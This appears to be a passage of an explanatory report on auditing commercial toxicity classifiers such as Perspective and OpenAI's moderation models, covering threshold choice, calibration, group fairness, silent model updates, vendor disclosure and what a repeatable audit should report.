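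The best threshold depends partly on what happens to flagged text. Talk, a comment system for publishers, uses Perspective with a default threshold of 0.8, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. Talk warns people whose comments exceed the threshold and lets them revise. If the new version still scores too high, a moderator decides whether to publish it. A false positive therefore takes up some of the writer's time, but when a guardrail blocks a chatbot's answer outright, the user may be unable to get around the mistake.

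A company can also have a person review only the texts that score close to the threshold. Jigsaw discourages full automation, but Hartmann and colleagues warn that moderators may trust a classifier's recommendation too much, in which case human review corrects fewer mistakes than the company expects.

### Perspective and Google at 0.7

Achara and Chhabra used a threshold of 0.5 for their main comparison, although Jigsaw recommends 0.7 or higher for Perspective. They therefore repeated the test at 0.7 for Perspective, Google and Clarifai. They left out OpenAI because they had taken its decisions directly from the service. At the higher threshold, Perspective's flag rates became fairer and Google's less fair. They plotted these results without giving the numbers, so the size of the changes is unclear.

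A change in the gap between flag rates doesn't necessarily mean that a service has become better or worse at treating groups alike. In the invented example, the gap varies with the threshold even though the scores stay the same:

| Threshold | Group A's flag rate | Group B's flag rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 50% | 0.3 |
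| 0.9 | 0% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gap is small when a classifier flags nearly all comments or nearly none. Google's service flagged a large share of comments at 0.5, so a higher threshold could have widened its gap. Perspective flagged far fewer, and a higher threshold could have narrowed its gap by leaving few comments flagged. This would explain both results, though only the score distributions could confirm it.

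Achara and Chhabra suggest that a fairness analysis can help a developer choose a threshold. A developer who looked only at flag rates could choose a threshold so high that the classifier never flags anything. The developer also needs the error rates, particularly for Perspective, which already missed about three-quarters of ToxiGen's harmful sentences at a threshold of 0.5.

### What a score of 0.7 means

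Perspective's scores are between 0 and 1, so it is tempting to read 0.7 as a 70% chance that a comment is toxic. That reading would be correct if the scores were calibrated to the traffic in question. A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s:

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s

For a score to be read as a probability of harm, 70% of the texts that score 0.7, for instance, would have to be harmful. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Toxic text usually makes up a much smaller share of real traffic, so a higher proportion of the texts with any given score is harmless than in that dataset.

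If the scores are calibrated for that balanced dataset, and a share π of real traffic is harmful, Bayes' theorem gives the probability p that a text with score s is harmful:

p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)]

| Score | Half of texts harmful | 8% harmful | 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 44% | 16% |

If 8% of texts are harmful, the share that crowd workers rated toxic in Civil Comments, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 17% chance of harm. This assumes that the harmful and harmless texts each resemble their counterparts in Jigsaw's balanced dataset. Both kinds of text could be different on a forum for programmers or in a chatbot for teenagers, so the developer would need to check the scores against labelled samples of its own traffic.

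A developer with calibrated probabilities can choose a threshold by comparing the costs of the two errors. Flagging a text does less expected harm than passing it when:

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing an attack is four times as bad as flagging a harmless text, the developer should flag texts with a probability of harm above 20%. By the formula above, this corresponds to a Perspective score of about 0.74 when 8% of traffic is harmful and 0.92 when 2% is. Two companies that weigh these errors the same way could therefore need quite different thresholds.

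### Different thresholds for different groups

A developer could use a separate threshold for each group. In the first example, a threshold of 0.5 for comments about A and 0.7 for comments about B would make both error rates 20% for both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. This works because every score for B is too high by the same amount.

With real scores, fixed thresholds for each group rarely equalise error rates. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds, showed that a developer can still equalise them by choosing randomly between two thresholds for some groups. Two people who posted identical borderline comments could then receive different decisions by chance, which would be hard to justify to the person whose comment was removed.

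Separate thresholds also require the developer to know which group each text is connected with. If the threshold depends on the group a text mentions, software can look for group names, but it will miss veiled references and need a rule for texts that mention two groups. If it depends on the writer's group, the company needs personal data or guesses about its users. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues want future classifiers to consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, but acknowledge that this would increase the personal data held about people who are especially vulnerable to its misuse.

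A more basic objection is that a higher threshold for text about a group also protects that group less. In the example, raising B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lets through one of the five attacks on B that the classifier caught at 0.5. Members of B might prefer the false positives, and calculating error rates can't settle that question.

Choosing thresholds by weighing false positives against missed harm can even lower the threshold for comments about a group that is often attacked. Crowd workers rated about 28% of the Civil Comments that mention gay people as toxic. With that share in the formula and the same 20% cut-off, the threshold for these comments would be 0.39, compared with 0.74 for comments in general. The developer would flag many more harmless comments about gay people because other people so often attack them. If the classifier also inflates the scores of harmless comments containing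 "gay", the calculation is wrong, since it is valid only if a score is equally strong evidence of harm for every group.

Keeping a single threshold also treats groups unequally when the scores are biased. Ideally, the vendor would correct the scores, but customers of a closed service can't. They can send borderline texts about the affected group to human reviewers instead. This takes somewhat longer but avoids automatically lowering the group's protection.

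### The same text with a new score

Vendors retrain classifiers to correct weaknesses and keep up with new slurs, but a retrained classifier can score the same text differently. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured this effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences that researchers use to test how readily language models produce toxic text. The dataset's creators had scored it with Perspective before September 2020 and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues scored it again in February 2023.

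The number of prompts with scores above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, but these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. So roughly one prompt in ten received a different label although its wording had not changed.

The lower scores could mean that the newer version of Perspective had improved and stopped flagging harmless prompts, or that it had started missing harmful ones. Telling which would require human labels.

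Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text that 37 language models had written for HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of text rated toxic changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell three places although its share stayed at 10.1%, because other models' shares had changed. The ranks make the disruption look larger than the scores do, because many of the models were so close together that small changes moved them several places. The least toxic models hardly moved.

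Changes in the scores themselves can also mislead. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, was published with an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. This metric is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over many prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations only a few months later, the result was 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and compared it with the published figure could have credited the method with an improvement of almost ten points that came entirely from changes in Perspective.

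Hidden updates cause a similar problem for fairness audits. If a second auditor finds a smaller gap between groups than the first did, the vendor may have fixed the bias, or one of the auditors may have made a mistake. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the changes they measured, and Jigsaw had told users that it couldn't notify them of every update.

One recommendation is to keep a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the researcher scores again whenever a new model joins a benchmark. If those scores change, the researcher rescores everything. An auditor can do the same before and after an audit. This detects a change and makes new comparisons possible, but it doesn't restore access to the old classifier.

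### Version numbers that identify too little

Vendors' service labels don't always identify the model. Perspective's interface was called v1alpha1 both in Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 tests and when Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues collected scores in 2026. Jigsaw publishes no version number for the model behind it, so a reader who sees "Perspective v1alpha1" knows which interface the auditor used but not which model scored the texts.

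Google Cloud lets callers choose between version 1 of its moderation model, the default, and version 2, which also returns severity scores for some categories. Google's reference gives no dates for either version. In July 2026, the latest entry in Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* was from 28 August 2023, when a new version of the interface entered public preview. Google may not have changed the moderation models since then, or it may have changed them without adding an entry.

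OpenAI is clearer. It gives its current model a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and on 28 April 2025 it gave six months' notice that it would retire text-moderation-007, the model Achara and Chhabra audited. Their audit dates from the same month, so other researchers had only those six months to repeat it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues also object to the alias omni-moderation-latest, because OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the name.

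Models with downloadable weights largely solve this problem because an auditor can keep a copy. If the model takes a written policy, the auditor must also keep the policy's exact wording. Detoxify, a widely used open alternative to Perspective, can be rerun years later. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, and they warn that it may score profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. A stable version makes such bias easier to study but does not remove it.

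### The Perspective archive

No one will be able to reproduce Perspective's scores after the service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February, so only people who already have access can still test it.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The scores cover toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat, and were collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026. The team tried to score about 6.2 million records, and most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each record includes the time of the query, which is the closest available substitute for a version number.

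The archive includes Civil Comments, HateCheck and the identity-term templates used by Dixon and colleagues. Researchers can use it to try new thresholds, check calibration, and compare error rates for groups where the original datasets have suitable labels. They can also measure how swapping group names in the templates changes the scores, because the archive contains scores for both versions. They can't test a new paraphrase or translation, since no one will be able to score it.

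For privacy and licensing reasons, the archive contains record identifiers and scores but no texts. Researchers have to obtain the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. The archive also covers only the 2026 service, so researchers can't use it to determine how Perspective would have scored a text in 2020 or whether an auditor made a mistake in 2024.

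### What the vendors disclose

Hartmann and colleagues compared the documentation of five services for their 2025 audit. The table gives part of the comparison.

| Service | Guidance on thresholds | Performance figures | Ethical considerations and caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None | None | None |
| Google | Customer must test and choose | None | None |
| Microsoft | None | None | None |
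| OpenAI | Customer must choose carefully | Yes | None |
| Perspective | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI later disclosed more in its document of 2 June 2026, where it defines each of its 13 categories and acknowledges that its models may be biased with respect to demographic attributes. It still gives no error rates by group, only average precision for each category. The evaluations date from 26 September 2024, and OpenAI notes that they don't cover more recent datasets or models.

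Average precision can't replace the missing rates, because it doesn't show how many harmless texts OpenAI's own true-or-false decision would flag. It also depends on the share of harmful texts in the test data. A classifier that ranked texts at random would have an average precision of about 0.5 if half of them were harmful and 0.02 if 2% were.

In its June 2026 documentation, Google Cloud still invites customers to define thresholds that suit their business, but warns that they "shouldn't depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." It gives no error rates, overall or by group, so customers have to measure these themselves. It lists nine languages as supported and five, including Hindi and Arabic, as having "limited" support, but doesn't say how much worse the service is in those five.

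Perspective disclosed the most, but its documentation had gaps too. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues also cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that the documentation omitted. A long post could therefore begin politely, end with a threat, and receive a low score. An auditor could find such a limit by moving an insult from the start of a long text to the end and comparing the scores.

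Published performance figures can also mislead even when they are accurate. Jigsaw reported AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data, but Perspective did much worse on three of the four datasets in Hartmann and colleagues' audit.

### Why vendors might disclose so little

Hartmann and colleagues suggest that companies may fear revealing trade secrets or helping people evade moderation, though the five vendors they audited did not give them this explanation. The concern about evasion is a reasonable ground for withholding some details, such as a list of phrases that the classifier misses. It is a weaker reason to withhold error rates by group, because anyone with access to the service can already try different wordings until one gets through.

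Vendors may also expect openness to attract criticism. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues caution that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, including evidence of its bias. A closed service may have fewer known faults only because outsiders can examine less of it. A customer who compared services by counting published complaints could therefore choose the least transparent one.

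### Who can run an audit

Outside auditors can usually send texts to a commercial service and record the results, but they can't inspect its training data or weights. Even this access takes money and time. Scoring 50,000 comments of 300 characters with Google's service would cost about $75 at the prices Hartmann and colleagues list. The same test would take about 14 hours with Perspective, which has a limit of one query per second.

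Many researchers can therefore run a basic comparison of error rates, at least if they already have labelled texts. Explaining individual mistakes with Shapley values takes much longer. Hartmann and colleagues needed two weeks of continuous requests to do this for Perspective and Microsoft's service.

The European Union's Digital Services Act provides some access to data, mainly from platforms. Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to data from very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues read the Act as covering Google as a very large platform, but not Jigsaw or the moderation services that such companies sell.

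If a covered platform uses one of these services, a researcher might still be able to request the scores and the decisions based on them. Those records could show how the classifier affects real users, which public test datasets can't. But to test robustness, the researcher would also need access to the classifier itself to score reworded texts.

### What a repeatable audit should report

Another researcher can repeat an audit, or work out why the results have changed, only if the original auditor reports enough detail. The minimum is:

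| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Version | Exact model name and any version number, plus the full policy for a guard model that accepts one |
| Date | When the auditor scored each text, and the scores of a control set before and after |
| Threshold | The threshold for each category and the rule for combining categories |
| Groups and labels | Whether a group wrote the text, is mentioned in it or speaks its dialect, and who judged the text harmful |
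| Errors | False positive and false negative rates for each group, with the number of texts |
| Rewording | Flip rates in both directions, and the flip rate when the auditor sends unchanged texts twice |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for each rate and for each gap between groups |

It is easy to overlook the margin of error when comparing error rates between groups. If an auditor tests 400 harmless texts about each of two groups and finds false positive rates of 10% and 15%, the gap is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points. The true gap could plausibly be close to zero or nearly 10 points.

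Auditors should also publish the raw scores where the vendor's terms allow it. A table of error rates at a threshold of 0.5 is little help to a developer who needs 0.8, but with the scores and labels the developer can recalculate both error rates for every group. If the vendor later retires the model, those scores may be the only remaining evidence of how it scored each text.
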